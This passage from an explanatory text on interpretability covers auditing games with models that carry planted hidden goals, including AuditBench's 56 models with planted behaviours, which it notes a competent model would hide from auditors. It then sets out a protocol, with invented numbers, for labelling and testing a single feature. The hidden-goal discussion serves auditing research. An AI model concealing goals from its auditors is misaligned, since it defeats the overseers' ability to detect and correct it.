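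Because the organisers knew the answer, they could check each team's conclusion and compare the techniques. With enough models with planted goals, organisers could also measure how far to trust agreement between teams. Suppose teams audit 40 such models and agree on an answer for 25. If 24 of those answers are right, agreement under these conditions is strong evidence. If only 15 are right, the teams must share some source of error, and organisers could look for it in the ten wrong answers. Some of the models should have no planted goal, to test whether the teams agree on one anyway.

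*AuditBench* (2026) provides material for this kind of test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours. An AI agent that investigated them did best with tools that did not look inside the model. Planted behaviours are hard to make realistic. Some of the models readily admitted theirs when asked, which a model that was competently hiding something would not do. Teams that do well on planted goals may therefore do worse on goals that arise by accident in training.

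### A protocol for one feature

An investigator can combine these precautions to study a single feature. The example below uses the tourism feature that Liu and colleagues found, but its numbers are invented.

1. Collect passages that activate the feature weakly, moderately and strongly, along with inactive passages on similar subjects. Set aside 100 of them, half active and half inactive, for testing.
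2. Have a person study the remaining examples before seeing any label. They write down what they think activates the feature, what nearly does but doesn't, and how confident they are. "No pattern" is an acceptable answer.
3. Give the same examples to unlike interpreters, such as a second person from another field and two language models from different companies. Nobody sees anyone else's label, and the models have no access to published descriptions of the feature.
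4. Ask each interpreter to predict, from their own label, which of the 100 test passages activate the feature. Compute the agreement between interpreters, then compare their predictions with the recorded activity.
5. Write down what should happen to the model's output if the label is right, then strengthen and suppress the feature to find out.

Suppose the first person's label is "tourism" and one model's is "travel". Both interpreters predict activity in 54 of the test passages and no activity in 34, and they disagree about the other 12, six in each direction. Their kappa is 0.75, which looks good, but the recordings show that the feature was inactive in 12 of the 54 passages where both expected activity. Those passages are about commuting and business trips, so both interpreters had a broader idea of the feature than the evidence supports. The investigator should narrow the label to holiday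 travel and test it on new passages, because the old ones influenced the new label.

The investigator might predict that strengthening the feature will make holiday destinations more likely after the words "We spent the week in". Someone who knows the prediction but not the results should then mark the holiday destinations in a mixed list of the words whose scores rose and fell most. Liu and colleagues' measure takes the share of the total rise that the prediction covers and subtracts a penalty for covered words that fell. If the rises total 10 units, 7 of them from destinations, and other destinations fall by a total of 1 unit, the measure gives 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Liu and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.5.

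The investigator should repeat the intervention with a few unrelated features at a similar strength, since that sentence makes place names likely anyway. Suppressing the feature in a real passage about tourism should have the opposite effect. If strengthening it promotes words such as "hotel" and "luggage", the prediction has failed, but the label may still correctly describe what activates the feature. The investigator can then keep the label for that purpose and write a separate description of the feature's effect, which needs a new test.
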